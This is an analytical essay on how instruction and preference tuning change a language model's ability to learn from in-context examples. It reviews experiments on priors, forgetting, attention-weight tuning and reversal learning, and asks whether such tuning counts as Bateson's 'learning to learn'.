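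The penalty for leaving the reference model is responsible for this. An answer with probability p contributes

p r − b p log(p/p_ref)

to the objective. The slope of this expression with respect to p is r − b log(p/p_ref) − b, which grows without limit as p approaches zero. At some point, giving the answer a little more probability always improves the objective, however poor its reward. The optimum cannot create possibilities either, because the penalty is infinite for any answer that had no probability under the reference model. It keeps exactly the same set of possible answers and only reweights them. A strict loss of alternatives cannot come from this optimum.

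Supervised tuning could also remove a rule, since it usually has no such penalty and its loss is lowest when answers absent from the data have zero probability. Training only approaches that point, because a standard language model converts scores into probabilities with an exponential function, which gives every token some probability. But the model can still lack a rule if its weights can no longer connect the examples to it. In practice, preference tuning also adjusts shared weights using a limited sample of prompts, so it could damage abilities that those prompts don't require.

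### Models confined to their training tasks

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) provide a clear experimental example of a model that gives no weight to tasks outside its training set. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, they trained small transformers, the kind of network that most language models use, on linear regression. Each task was a list w of eight numbers. A prompt held up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output equal to the sum of the inputs weighted by w, plus some noise. The training prompts used a fixed set of M tasks.

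The best possible predictor for those prompts is the Bayesian formula with an equal prior on the M tasks and zero on everything else. It estimates w as a weighted average of the training tasks:

ŵ = Σ_i w_i exp(−E_i/2σ²) / Σ_i exp(−E_i/2σ²)

E_i is the total squared error of task i on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The best predictor for tasks in general is ridge regression, which fits w to the examples while keeping the values in w small. It corresponds to a bell-shaped prior over every possible w.

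Suppose each task has a single weight, its slope, and the only training tasks had slopes of 1 and 3, but the examples in the prompt follow a slope of 1.8. The first predictor can only choose between the two training slopes, so as examples accumulate, the probability it assigns to the nearer one, 1, approaches 100%, even though that slope is wrong. The ridge regression estimate approaches 1.8.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer closely matched the first predictor and did badly on new tasks. With enough tasks, it matched ridge regression instead. The threshold was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training on the same tasks moved the model towards the memorized set. Above it, more training moved the model towards ridge regression, and so towards a broader prior than its training data justified, even though memorizing the set would have given a lower training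 loss.

The threshold was surprisingly low. As the number of weights in w doubled from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the threshold roughly doubled each time, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same two kinds of predictor, one limited to the training tasks and one covering the whole range of tasks, in two other settings, classification and drawing balls from urns.

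These transformers started from random weights, so the experiments show how a model can come to have a restricted set of tasks, but not that fine-tuning would take away a broad set the model already had. The threshold also does not translate into a number of instruction-tuning datasets because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks and count them.

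### Forgetting as skewed task inference

In 2023 Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that much of what looks like forgetting after fine-tuning is a change in task inference. On their account, a language model infers the task from its prompt, and fine-tuning skews this inference towards the fine-tuning tasks. The model then fails at an old task because it treats the prompt as an example of a fine-tuning task. If so, making the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data should bring the old ability back. They found that translating prompts out of English, the main language of the fine-tuning data, recovered some of the in-context learning ability that instruction tuning had apparently removed.

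Tang and colleagues describe a failure that fits this account well, though they call it forgetting. They tuned three models to estimate the nutritional content of meals described in English. A tuned model answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Before tuning, the models recognized 98.8% of queries unrelated to food, and afterwards only 22.6%. The models could probably still tell a greeting from a meal, but treated almost any input as a nutrition query. A test with examples of ordinary conversation in the prompt would have shown how firmly tuning had fixed this interpretation.

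In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far such suppression goes, using an artificial language whose rules were all known to them. Each symbol can expand into any of several interchangeable pairs of symbols, and this expansion repeats over several levels. They trained a transformer on the full language, then fine-tuned it on text that used only half of the expansions. The share of omitted expansions in the model's own output soon fell from about half to nearly zero. But when omitted expansions appeared in the prompt, the model still interpreted them correctly and used them to predict what came next. That ability deteriorated only after orders of magnitude more training steps.

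The two stages had different causes. When Luo and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, the time to suppression scaled with 1/rate and the time to real loss with 1/rate². A steady push in one direction would produce the first pattern, and accumulating random changes would produce the second. A penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values delayed or prevented the real loss but did not change the early suppression.

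A small model trained on English and French behaved similarly. When it was fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped producing French well before step 100, but it lost the ability to use French in its prompt only after step 100. The model recovered French at once if the researchers reintroduced it before then, though relearning was much harder if they waited longer. Long, narrow training can therefore cause the kind of loss that the penalised preference optimum rules out.

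The experiment shows that the model retained the deleted rules, but it could not show whether examples in a prompt would lead the model to use them again. Each expansion in the artificial language is an independent random choice, so deleted expansions in a prompt don't make another one more likely.

*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* addresses that question by fitting a formula with separate terms for the prior, K and task knowledge to its small models' performance at different numbers of examples. Before tuning, the fitted priors for the artificial text sources were roughly equal, which was correct, and K was higher for longer examples. After modest supervised tuning on one source, the fitted prior shifted strongly towards it, while the model's knowledge of each source changed much less. Larger models needed more tuning before the prior shifted. As preference optimization continued,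 the formula and every alternative the researchers tried fitted the results increasingly poorly. Separating prior from knowledge may therefore describe supervised tuning better than preference tuning.

Evidence from released models is less direct. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) fine-tuned four post-trained models on documents containing new facts in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. Skills that post-training had improved, such as following instructions and mathematics, fell most, while scores on tests that post-training had hardly affected barely changed. The correlation between a skill's earlier gain and its later drop was about 0.9. This suggests that much of post-training is a reversible adjustment on top of the base model, though part of the correlation is expected because skills that post-training didn't improve had no gains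 to lose.

### Which weights the tuning changes

Fine-tuning might leave task inference intact if it changed only the parts of the network that don't perform it. In an attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much each earlier token counts, and the value matrix determines what information it contributes. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) analyzes what happens when training changes all three matrices or only the value matrix. It uses linear attention, a simplified form that allows exact solutions.

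The tasks are again linear regressions, y = θ·x plus noise, where the d numbers in θ define the task. Pretraining covers random values of θ, so with no examples the model predicts zero, the average over all tasks. With many examples, its error falls to the level of the noise. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a single task, θ_0, with no examples in the prompt.

The table gives the squared errors the theory predicts when d = 5, the noise has variance 0.1, the inputs are independent with variance 1, and θ_0 has length 1. "Many examples" means the limit as the number of examples grows. The opposite task replaces θ_0 with −θ_0.

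| Training | Tuned task, no examples | Tuned task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All matrices tuned | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Value matrix only | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Value matrix only, with few-shot prompts too | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Tuning all the matrices gives perfect results without examples and ruins the use of examples, even on the task the model was tuned for. The solution shows why. The tuned model's prediction works out as

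θ_0·(average of all inputs in the prompt) + (average of all labels in the prompt)/w

where w is a positive number that the training leaves open, and the missing label counts as zero. If the prompt contains only the new input, the average is that input and the prediction is right. Every example added to the prompt dilutes it. With many examples both averages approach zero, and so does the prediction.

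A changed prior cannot explain this failure, because a prior in favour of θ_0 would have helped on the tuned task. The query and key matrices no longer compare the new input with the inputs in the examples, so the model cannot infer a rule from the examples. Training without examples never penalised the model for losing that comparison. Longpre and colleagues' instruction-tuned model did worse on MMLU when the prompt had examples, unless some of its training prompts had them too. It may have had a milder form of the same problem.

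If training leaves the query and key matrices unchanged, it preserves the comparison. With many examples, the prediction becomes (θ + θ_0/(d + 4))·x, which is the correct rule plus a small lean towards the tuned task. Unlike the effect of a prior, this lean doesn't fade as the prompt gains examples. It resembles the bonus for an answer in the worked example. The lean shrinks as d grows, so tuning the value matrix barely harms in-context learning. Adding few-shot prompts to the training removes the lean on the tuned task but doubles it on the opposite one.

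These proofs cover a single simplified layer that solves regressions. Lee and colleagues also tried the idea on a real model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which they tuned on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU with no examples in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Matrices tuned | Humanities, no examples | Humanities, seven examples | Science and mathematics, seven examples |
|---|---|---|---|
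| None | 63.6 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
| Query, key and value | 69.3 | 66.1 | 66.7 |
| Query only | 66.1 | 68.6 | 71.2 |
| Key only | 66.4 | 69.1 | 74.1 |
| Value only | 70.2 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Value only, with few-shot prompts too | 69.6 | 68.4 | 65.3 |

Tuning only the value matrix gave the largest gain without examples and reduced few-shot accuracy less than tuning everything. It still lowered accuracy on humanities questions with seven examples by 2.4 points, so Lee and colleagues' statement that it preserves few-shot performance is too strong for this model. Tuning only the key matrix led to a smaller loss, about 1 point, which the theory would not predict, but also a smaller gain. The test had 1,000 questions across four subject areas, so differences of 2 or 3 points may come from a few questions. Zhou and colleagues' work on hybrid models provides stronger support, since restoring the weights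 that control attention to earlier tokens recovered much of the lost recall.

### Whether models are Bayesian at all

This account assumes that models at least approximate Bayesian inference, and there is good evidence against taking this literally. The formula multiplies the examples' factors together, so the order of the examples cannot affect the result. But Zhao and colleagues found that swapping two examples could lower a small GPT-3 model's accuracy almost to chance.

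*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a less obvious requirement, the martingale property. Any Bayesian learner must have this property when the order of the data is irrelevant. Suppose a model has seen 50 tosses of a coin and gives heads a probability of 60% on the next. If it then generates 25 more tosses itself, those tosses contain no new information about the coin, so its probability of heads, averaged over many such continuations, should still be 60%.

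Falck and colleagues checked whether the average of the generated values drifted, whether successive values had the right correlations, and whether the model's uncertainty shrank at the right rate as it saw more data. They tested models from Llama 2 and Mistral to GPT-4 on coin tosses, numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and invented medical records. On coin tosses, most models passed when the continuation was half as long as the data, although GPT-4 often failed. Failures were more common when the continuation was twice as long as the data. On the bell-shaped distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test.

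Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian. The conclusion holds for exact inference, but their tests are demanding because, as they note, small errors build up over a long continuation. A 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps, so they gave more weight to short continuations. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than the largest GPT-3 on coin tosses, and the researchers suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. If they are right, tuning can also change how closely a model approximates Bayesian inference, which no quantity in the formula measures.

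The curves of performance against number of examples do not settle whether models use Bayesian inference. On the small artificial models, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. On seven released models, a logistic curve with no Bayesian motivation fitted slightly better. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* concludes only that real models' behaviour is compatible with Bayesian inference. It is safest to treat a fitted "prior" as a summary of how many examples a model needs, which can be useful even if nothing inside the model computes it.

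### Telling the changes apart

A single few-shot score cannot identify what tuning has changed. In the worked example, a model that gives the flipped-label task starting odds of one in a million produces the flipped label 10.06% of the time after three examples, and a model that gives the task no probability produces it 10.00% of the time. After eight examples, the figures are 88% and 10%. No finite prompt can prove that a task is missing, because its prior could always be too small for that number of examples to overcome. With starting odds of 1 to 10³⁰, the flipped-label task would need 32 examples to become more likely than the usual one.

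Measuring the base and tuned models at many prompt lengths, and recording probabilities as well as top answers, would separate most of the possibilities. If the simple account is roughly right, each change should leave its own mark:

| What tuning changed | Effect as examples are added | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | The tuned model lags by a fixed number of examples | Stating the rule in words closes most of the gap |
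| Weight of examples | The tuned model needs a multiple of the base model's number | It is also slower with arbitrary labels |
| Sharpness | The top answer changes at the same point, but mistakes cost more loss | One rescaling of the probabilities removes the difference |
| Bonus for an answer | The tuned model levels off short of the base model | The shortfall affects only answers that tuning disfavoured |
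| Set of tasks | The tuned model never adopts the rule | Stating the rule does not help, and retraining is slow |

The flipped-label results narrow the possible explanations a little for Flan-PaLM. If each of its 32 examples had favored the flipped rule by 9 to 1, only a prior of around 1 to 10³⁰ against that rule could have outweighed them. Either the examples counted for much less than that, or something other than the prior kept the model from following them. A general drop in the weight of examples is unlikely, since Flan-PaLM was on average better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels. A fixed bonus for answers that agree with the ordinary meaning of words would fit both results. The flipped rule was probably not missing from the model, because a short course of symbol tuning that contained no flipped labels raised the flipped-label scores so much.

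When prompts give no clear answer, the speed of retraining may be the most useful check. In Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, it distinguished a language the model had stopped producing from one it had begun to lose. Very long prompts are less reliable because, for reasons unrelated to their prior, many models get worse as prompts grow. A tuned model that never adopts a rule might lack it, or might have stopped making good use of its examples before there were enough of them. Testing the same prompt lengths with a rule that has high prior probability in both models would show how much of the failure is due to length alone.

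## Whether this fine-tuning counts as Bateson's learning to learn

Fine-tuning can change how many examples a model needs before it adopts a rule. If an animal changed in a similar way, Bateson would call it Learning II, or learning to learn. Applying his term to language models is an interpretation, because he wrote his essay decades before they existed and nobody seems to have published a mapping between his levels and the stages of training. Brown and colleagues describe a similar structure, with training as an outer loop around the model's adaptation to a prompt, but their description comes from machine-learning research.

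Bateson did consider machines, though. He thought that many very simple devices show zero learning, so it is more useful to ask which level of learning a machine reaches than whether it can learn.

### Three ways to assign the levels

Whether tuning is Learning II depends on what counts as Learning I. Three assignments are plausible:

- **Prompt reading:** adapting to examples in a prompt is Learning I, and tuning that changes this adaptation is Learning II.
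- **Fixed-circuit reading:** adapting to a prompt is zero learning, because the weights stay the same and the model only responds differently to different inputs.
- **Training reading:** changing the weights to correct an answer is Learning I. Learning II is a by-product of many such changes, and shows in how the model responds to later training.

The prompt reading fits a simple case well. Suppose the review "Amazing." appears at the start of a prompt and again after 16 examples with flipped labels. The model favours "positive" the first time and "negative" the second. The review and the two possible labels are the same, but the choice has changed, as Learning I requires. This counts even though the model made no mistake to correct. The example labels don't depend on the model's answers, just as food follows the buzzer whatever the dog does, and Bateson counts Pavlovian conditioning as Learning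 I. The change also counts even though it ends with the prompt, because his list of Learning I includes both habituation, in which an animal stops responding to a repeated disturbance, and its loss after a long gap.

This reading suits task learning better than task recognition. When a model only recognises a task, it uses the examples to identify which set of alternatives to choose from, so they work as context markers. The model does not have to learn which label goes with which review. Tuning that improves recognition could still be Learning II, which for Bateson includes changes in the use of context markers.

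Bateson's essay also supports the fixed-circuit reading. One of his examples of zero learning is an electronic circuit whose connections are "soldered in", so that signals passing through it do not change its structure. A model's weights likewise stay fixed while it processes a prompt. On this view, 20 examples are just a longer input than two, and the model resembles von Neumann's player, which does the same computations whenever it faces the same problem.

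But the same argument would reduce a dog's conditioning to zero learning, which is why Bateson assumes that contexts can recur. A defender of the fixed-circuit reading could reply that the dog's nervous system changes between trials, whereas the model's weights do not. However, the state of the running system does change as the prompt grows, because software normally stores the model's activations for earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones.

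The disagreement is therefore about whether the learner includes the stored activations or only the weights. If it is only the weights, adaptation to a prompt is zero learning, but if it also includes the activations, its response to the same review changes. Bateson's premise supports including them, since a model that treated every review in a prompt as entirely unlike the others could not gain anything from examples.

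The training reading is in one respect the closest to the animal experiments, because each training step corrects a choice within a fixed set by raising the probability of one token in the vocabulary. Similarly, Hull's subjects only memorized one sequence of syllables after another, and their improvement at memorizing was a by-product. On this reading, though, the test for Learning II is whether the model learns differently from its next round of training, and few experiments have measured that.

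### Learning II without any tuning

The prompt reading has the awkward consequence that a single prompt may be enough for Learning II. Coda-Forno and colleagues gave GPT-3 five linear functions in a row, with five points from each. The functions mostly sloped downwards and had intercepts near −100, but the model started out predicting rising functions with positive values. After two functions it predicted that the next would slope downwards, and after three its predicted intercept had moved towards −100. Its errors fell from one function to the next and from one point to the next within a function.

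In a second experiment, the model made ten choices between two slot machines at each of five imaginary casinos. Its estimate of the average payout fell from 545 points before the first casino to about 6 by the end, much closer to the true range. It also made better choices at later casinos, partly because it more consistently chose the machine that seemed better.

When a model improves from one task to the next within a prompt, it shows the same kind of improvement that Harlow found in his monkeys, with no change to its weights. If this is Learning II, then tuning that made the model improve faster across tasks within a prompt would be Learning III, though nobody seems to have tested for that. The levels therefore depend on what the experimenter treats as one context, and a result counts as Learning II only once the experimenter has specified that context.

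### The case for calling tuning Learning II

On the prompt reading, some meta-training clearly passes Bateson's main test, a change in how quickly the learner picks up the correct behaviour in a later context. For example, Dong and colleagues' model gained more from extra labelled rows after training on artificial tables. MetaICL, from Min and colleagues, is a weaker case because much of its gain may have come from recognition.

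Slower learning also counts as Learning II if it comes from a wrong expectation. A monkey trained on colour problems may be slow to learn a shape problem because it expects colour to matter, but it has still learned something about the problems it meets. Similarly, Flan-PaLM followed flipped labels less than PaLM did, perhaps because it had learned what label words usually mean in a prompt. A loss of flexibility is therefore not evidence against Learning II.

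The test concerns the speed of learning, however, so a lower score is not enough to pass. A lower prior for a rule and a lower weight for each example both pass because they slow learning down. Sharper probabilities don't pass. A fixed bonus for one answer is a doubtful case because it changes the model's final choice but not how fast the model works out the rule, which is more like replacing one response with another.

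Chat models may also have acquired new context markers. Their prompts always use the same special tokens to show where the user's turn and the assistant's turn begin. These tokens carry almost no information about the request, but they indicate that the next text should be a helpful answer rather than, for example, another question. Opening words such as "Classify the following" could work similarly.

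In Bateson's circle-and-ellipse experiment, the sights and smells of the laboratory marked the context. If chat markers do the same for a model, removing them while keeping the same examples should weaken the effect of fine-tuning. Kotha's team found a similar effect when they translated prompts out of English. But format cannot explain everything, since Sorensen and colleagues found losses even with the best of three prompt formats.

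### Does tuning only re-rank the alternatives?

Bateson's standard example of Learning II is a change in the set of alternatives from which a learner chooses, and much fine-tuning may leave that set unchanged. At the optimum of preference tuning, every answer that was possible before is still possible. Flan-PaLM recovered its ability to follow flipped labels after symbol tuning, which suggests that it had never lost the flipped rule.

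One reply is that the definition covers any change in the process of Learning I and gives a change in the set of alternatives only as an example. A model that became slower to adopt a rule would then qualify even if the rule never disappeared from the set.

"Set" may also mean the alternatives a learner can reach in the time it has. A monkey that chooses by side can still see the objects and pick up either one, but objects are not among the alternatives it chooses between. For a model, the reachable set could be all the rules it would adopt from a prompt with at most n examples.

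In the earlier worked example, a lower prior delayed the switch to the flipped rule from the third example to the seventh. Tuning with this effect would remove the rule from the reachable set for prompts with three to six examples, but not for longer ones. The set then depends on how many examples the experimenter chooses to include, and any large enough re-ranking changes the set. This makes Learning II a matter of degree, but Bateson's own tests also depend on how many trials an animal needs.

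### Is training more like evolution?

Another objection is that a model does not correct itself, because developers choose the data, the target answers and when to stop. Buckman's *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* lists several ways that networks differ from human learners. Networks have separate phases for training and use, and they need orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, while fine-tuning needs a large dataset. If training is like evolution, tuning changes a capacity that the model inherits, so it is not Learning II, which happens within one animal's life.

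Someone else's choice of data doesn't determine whether fine-tuning counts as learning to learn, since Harlow chose all 344 of his monkeys' problems. Evolution selects among individuals that differ, whereas gradient descent repeatedly changes one network in response to that network's errors. Evolution also leaves far more to later learning than pretraining does. According to *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, about 99.9% of what people know comes from their own experience, because a genome could not hold it. A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining and learns only a tiny amount in context, so if pretraining were its evolution, it would have inherited nearly everything it knows.

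Training may fall between human evolution and on-the-spot learning. zby's *LLM learning phases fall between human learning modes rather than mapping onto them* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who places pretraining and reinforcement learning there, and in-context learning between people's long-term and short-term learning.

Bateson also sees more options than "innate" and "learned". He asks up to what level learning has an effect and down to what level genes do. For example, genes may fix how well a man's skin can tan in the sun, or he may be able to increase that ability, in which case genes act at a higher level. Even if we treat pretraining as a language model's inheritance, we can still ask whether later training changes its capacity to learn from a prompt. The comparison with evolution is therefore a better objection to calling pretraining Learning II than to calling tuning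 Learning II.

### Why is the change so easy to undo?

Bateson calls the results of Learning II almost ineradicable, but fairly modest retraining reversed several effects of tuning. This retraining included symbol tuning, Spectrum Tuning and the recognition training that Dierking and colleagues gave their one-sided models.

But Bateson's definition doesn't include durability. He infers it from the way people's expectations shape what happens to them. During supervised retraining, the model's expectations don't affect which examples it sees, so a wrong expectation can't lead to experiences that confirm it. By his reasoning, the change should therefore be easier to undo than in people.

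Bateson's remarks on reward suggest something similar. An animal rewarded for every correct response learns quickly but stops responding fairly soon after the rewards end. Occasional rewards make learning slower, but the animal persists for longer because it has learned that a missing reward does not mean a wrong response. Instruction-tuning data resembles constant reward because its label words always keep their ordinary meanings. This is only an analogy, but developers could test it by tuning one model on labels that always keep their usual meanings and another on labels that usually do. They could then compare how much retraining each model needs before it follows flipped labels.

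If instruction tuning trained a model to rely on the meanings of labels and symbol tuning then trained it not to, one result of Learning II has replaced another. The replacement would count as Learning III, a higher level, only if each further change of this kind became easier.

### Switching tasks within a prompt

A prompt that changes task partway through is a small version of a reversal experiment. Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Sticks*, trained small transformers from scratch on two kinds of function of two inputs. In the formulas, w₁ and w₂ are random numbers that differ from one sequence to the next:

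- linear: y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
- quadratic: y = (w₁x₁² + w₂x₂²)/√3

Every training sequence contained only one function, but the order of training differed between models. A "sequential" model trained on linear functions for the first half of training and quadratic ones for the second. A "mixed" model started with linear functions and then trained on an equal mixture of both. A "random" model trained on the mixture throughout.

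In the test, a prompt gave up to 20 examples of a linear function and then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and the model had to predict another point on the quadratic. For all three models, errors generally rose with the number of linear examples and fell with the number of quadratic ones, though each further quadratic example helped less. The sequential model recovered fastest from the switch. The random model recovered least, and after many linear examples, extra quadratic ones improved its predictions only slightly.

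Sequential training may not have made the model more flexible, because the model had much larger errors when the prompt switched from quadratic to linear functions. The other two models did about equally well in both directions. The sequential model was trained last on quadratic functions, which may have biased it toward them. It would then recover quickly when the new function matched that bias and slowly when it didn't, as Bateson predicts for Learning II. Rød and colleagues think the model had partly forgotten linear functions, which would also explain the result. Its errors on prompts with only linear examples would help separate the two explanations, because errors caused by bias should shrink as examples accumulate, while errors caused by forgetting should not.

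Like reversal learning, the experiment measures how long old evidence interferes with new evidence. But each prompt had only one switch, and Bateson's test requires a series of reversals. The training sequences had no switches, so all three models had trained only on prompts where every example was evidence about the same function. Relying on all the examples was correct in training but became a mistake after a switch. A closer parallel to Harlow's experiment would train a model on sequences with many switches, then test whether it recovers faster from the later switches in a new sequence.

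### Reversal learning in released models

In *Reflection-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested 16 released models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one task, a model chose repeatedly between two options, one of which paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped halfway through. Most models roughly followed the win-stay, lose-shift policy that Harlow's monkeys had learned, although several of the weaker ones failed to adapt to the swap.

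In a harder task, one option always gave a reward and the other never did, and the two swapped every two trials for 20 blocks. No model learned the pattern, and all kept making mistakes to the end. Win-stay, lose-shift gets only half the choices right here, because the first choice in each new block is always wrong. To do better, a model has to switch before it sees a loss.

These models showed no Learning II by Bateson's criterion, but that verdict is too harsh because many of them began with the policy that monkeys reach after long practice. Those models could improve only by anticipating the swap, which is more than reversal experiments usually require of an animal.

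Li and colleagues also used a card-sorting test in which the correct rule changed every 12 trials without warning. Average accuracy was 80% on the first rule (shape), 44% on the second (colour) and 26% on the third (number). When the three rules came round again, accuracy was 76%, 47% and 45%. Only the score for number rose much, so there is little sign that the models had learned to expect changes. They tended to go back to sorting by shape, the first rule they had learned.

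Newer models have been given harder tests. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models a 90-turn scheduling job with three groups of tools that did the same work. Only one group was reliable at a time, and the reliable group changed without notice after turns 15, 40 and 65. Ye split each run into branches to compare a return to an earlier group with a move to one that had never worked before. The table shows the share of tool calls that went to the reliable group after a change.

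| Model | First group again, at the second change | First group again, at the third change | New group, at the second change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82% | 80% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53% | 52% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 64% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 46% | 25% |

All four models returned to tools that had worked before more readily than they adopted new ones. None did better at the third change than at the second, so they showed no sign of learning that the tools change, although there were only three changes. GPT-5.5's low shares are misleading because it often called tools from several groups at once and completed its task on 87% of turns even after a move to a new group.

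In two other settings, Ye described the same groups of tools either as rival providers or as parts of one service. The models usually used fewer groups per turn when they were described as rivals. In one of the settings, GPT-5.5 dropped from five groups to about one. The descriptions worked much like context markers, indicating whether to choose among the groups or combine them.

Ye also told the models to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure, a policy known as win-stay, lose-shift. On a score that is high only if an agent uses the reliable tools after every change, GPT-5.5 rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo and Gemini barely improved. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek could evidently follow the policy but did not adopt it by default.

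None of these results shows what tuning contributed, because none compares a model before and after tuning. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on records of people taking part in psychology experiments, allows a rough comparison. Its training data included a task with several reversals, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that it adapted only weakly and inconsistently to a single reversal, and in some runs never switched. Li and colleagues found that it did no better on their tests than the post-trained Llama model it was built from. Training a model to predict the choices of people who can handle reversals does not necessarily teach the model to handle them.

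Sampling settings can also affect such results. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4.1 switched after at most about 10% of losses when the settings allowed little randomness. With the most random settings, Gemini switched after as many as 51% of losses. A comparison of base and tuned models would have to use the same settings for both.

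*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) uses a task that would suit a comparison between a tuned model and its base model. Two hidden rules alternate over 10 to 16 blocks, and each change of rule swaps the correct response to all four made-up words. A model that has learned how the changes work could correct all four responses after a single mistake. If the tuned model reached that point after fewer blocks, tuning would have changed how it learns about reversals.

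### When earlier training changes later training

The training reading needs a different kind of evidence. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages. An earlier version, *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks*, called implicit meta-learning "meta-out-of-context learning". "Out-of-context" means that the model uses information from its training data that is not in the prompt.

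The first stage gave famous people made-up names. A definition might state that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and separate training items contained questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters. Definitions with one string always agreed with the answers, which would describe xyz as a queen, while definitions with the other string never agreed with them. The second stage contained definitions of new names, with the same two strings, but no questions.

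When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model answered more accurately if the definition had started with the reliable string, even though it had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it was larger when the researchers asked directly who a name stood for. The effect first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and grew with model size.

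On the training reading, absorbing a definition is Learning I, and a change in how much the model absorbs is Learning II. The two strings are almost pure context markers, because they meant nothing before the first stage and came to indicate how to treat the text after them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider the simpler interpretation that the model learned that one string means "is" and the other means "is not". Even then, the model would have changed how it uses context markers, which is Learning II.

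One result does not fully fit this interpretation. When the researchers asked which person a name referred to, the model did best on definitions that began with a third string it had never seen. The researchers have no explanation for this, but the model may have learned to discount the unreliable string more than to trust the reliable one. They also used only artificial data, so the effect might be weak or absent in ordinary post-training.

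*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) comes close to Bateson's contrast between Pavlovian and instrumental experiments. Schulz trained pairs of identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B on a game in which a model answers A or B twice. In each pair, one copy usually got a reward for answering B and then A, while the other got the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both then learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens.

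The copies that had controlled their rewards learned the new game faster in all eight pairs. Their average improvement in expected reward was 4.0 percentage points larger, and the result held for other starting models and for a model about three times the size. However, practice at one rule gave little measurable help with its reversal. For the sequence opposite to the rewarded one, the advantage in the larger set of runs was only 0.6 points and could have been due to chance.

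Bateson's account predicts that copies without control would learn more slowly than copies that had received no rewards, but Schulz found that they learned about as fast. The difference between copies with and without control therefore came mostly from the benefit of control. However, the training lasted only 64 updates, which might have been too short to establish a harmful expectation.

The two copies in each pair had also practised different answers, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both trained on the same prewritten answers and received the same number of rewards. One copy always received its rewards after the same sequence of answers, while the other received them at random. The first copy learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by 8.7 points on average.

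For the first experiment, Schulz also built a simplified mathematical copy of each model to find the source of the advantage. Almost all of it came from how strongly a training step moved the model's answers, and hardly any from the answers the model started with. This is a change in the process of learning, as Bateson's definition requires, but it does not show that the model had learned to expect control over its rewards. Consistent rewards push the weights repeatedly in one direction, and that alone might make later training faster.

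### Verdicts

| Kind of training | Prompt reading | Fixed-circuit reading | Training reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-training | Learning II, most clearly for tables of numbers | Learning I | Untested |
| Instruction tuning | Probably Learning II, both helpful and harmful | Learning I | Possible, on indirect evidence |
| Preference tuning | Possible, but not established | Learning I | Possible, on indirect evidence |

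On the prompt reading, meta-training has the strongest claim to being learning to learn because it can make a model gain more from each example of an unfamiliar task. Instruction tuning probably qualifies too, because it had opposite effects on what Flan-PaLM could learn from examples, depending on whether the labels had a relevant meaning. The evidence from released models does not separate the effects of preference tuning from those of the other training stages, or show whether the models learned more slowly or only started from a worse guess. The best evidence that preference tuning qualifies is the small artificial experiment in which preference optimization changed the shape of the learning curve.

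On the fixed-circuit reading, all three kinds of training are Learning I because they replace one set of fixed responses with another. No experiment with prompts could show a higher level of learning, no matter how much faster the model learned from its examples. This reading is consistent, but it ignores the difference Bateson introduced his levels to describe, because it puts a model that has memorized one new answer at the same level as a model that has become better at learning from any table.

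On the training reading, the experiments by Krasheninnikov and colleagues and by Schulz show that Learning II can occur in language models. The first used supervised training and the second used rewards, so they are indirect evidence about instruction tuning and preference tuning, but neither tested the standard form of these methods. To test them directly, researchers could train a base model and its tuned versions on the same new task and compare how quickly they learn it.
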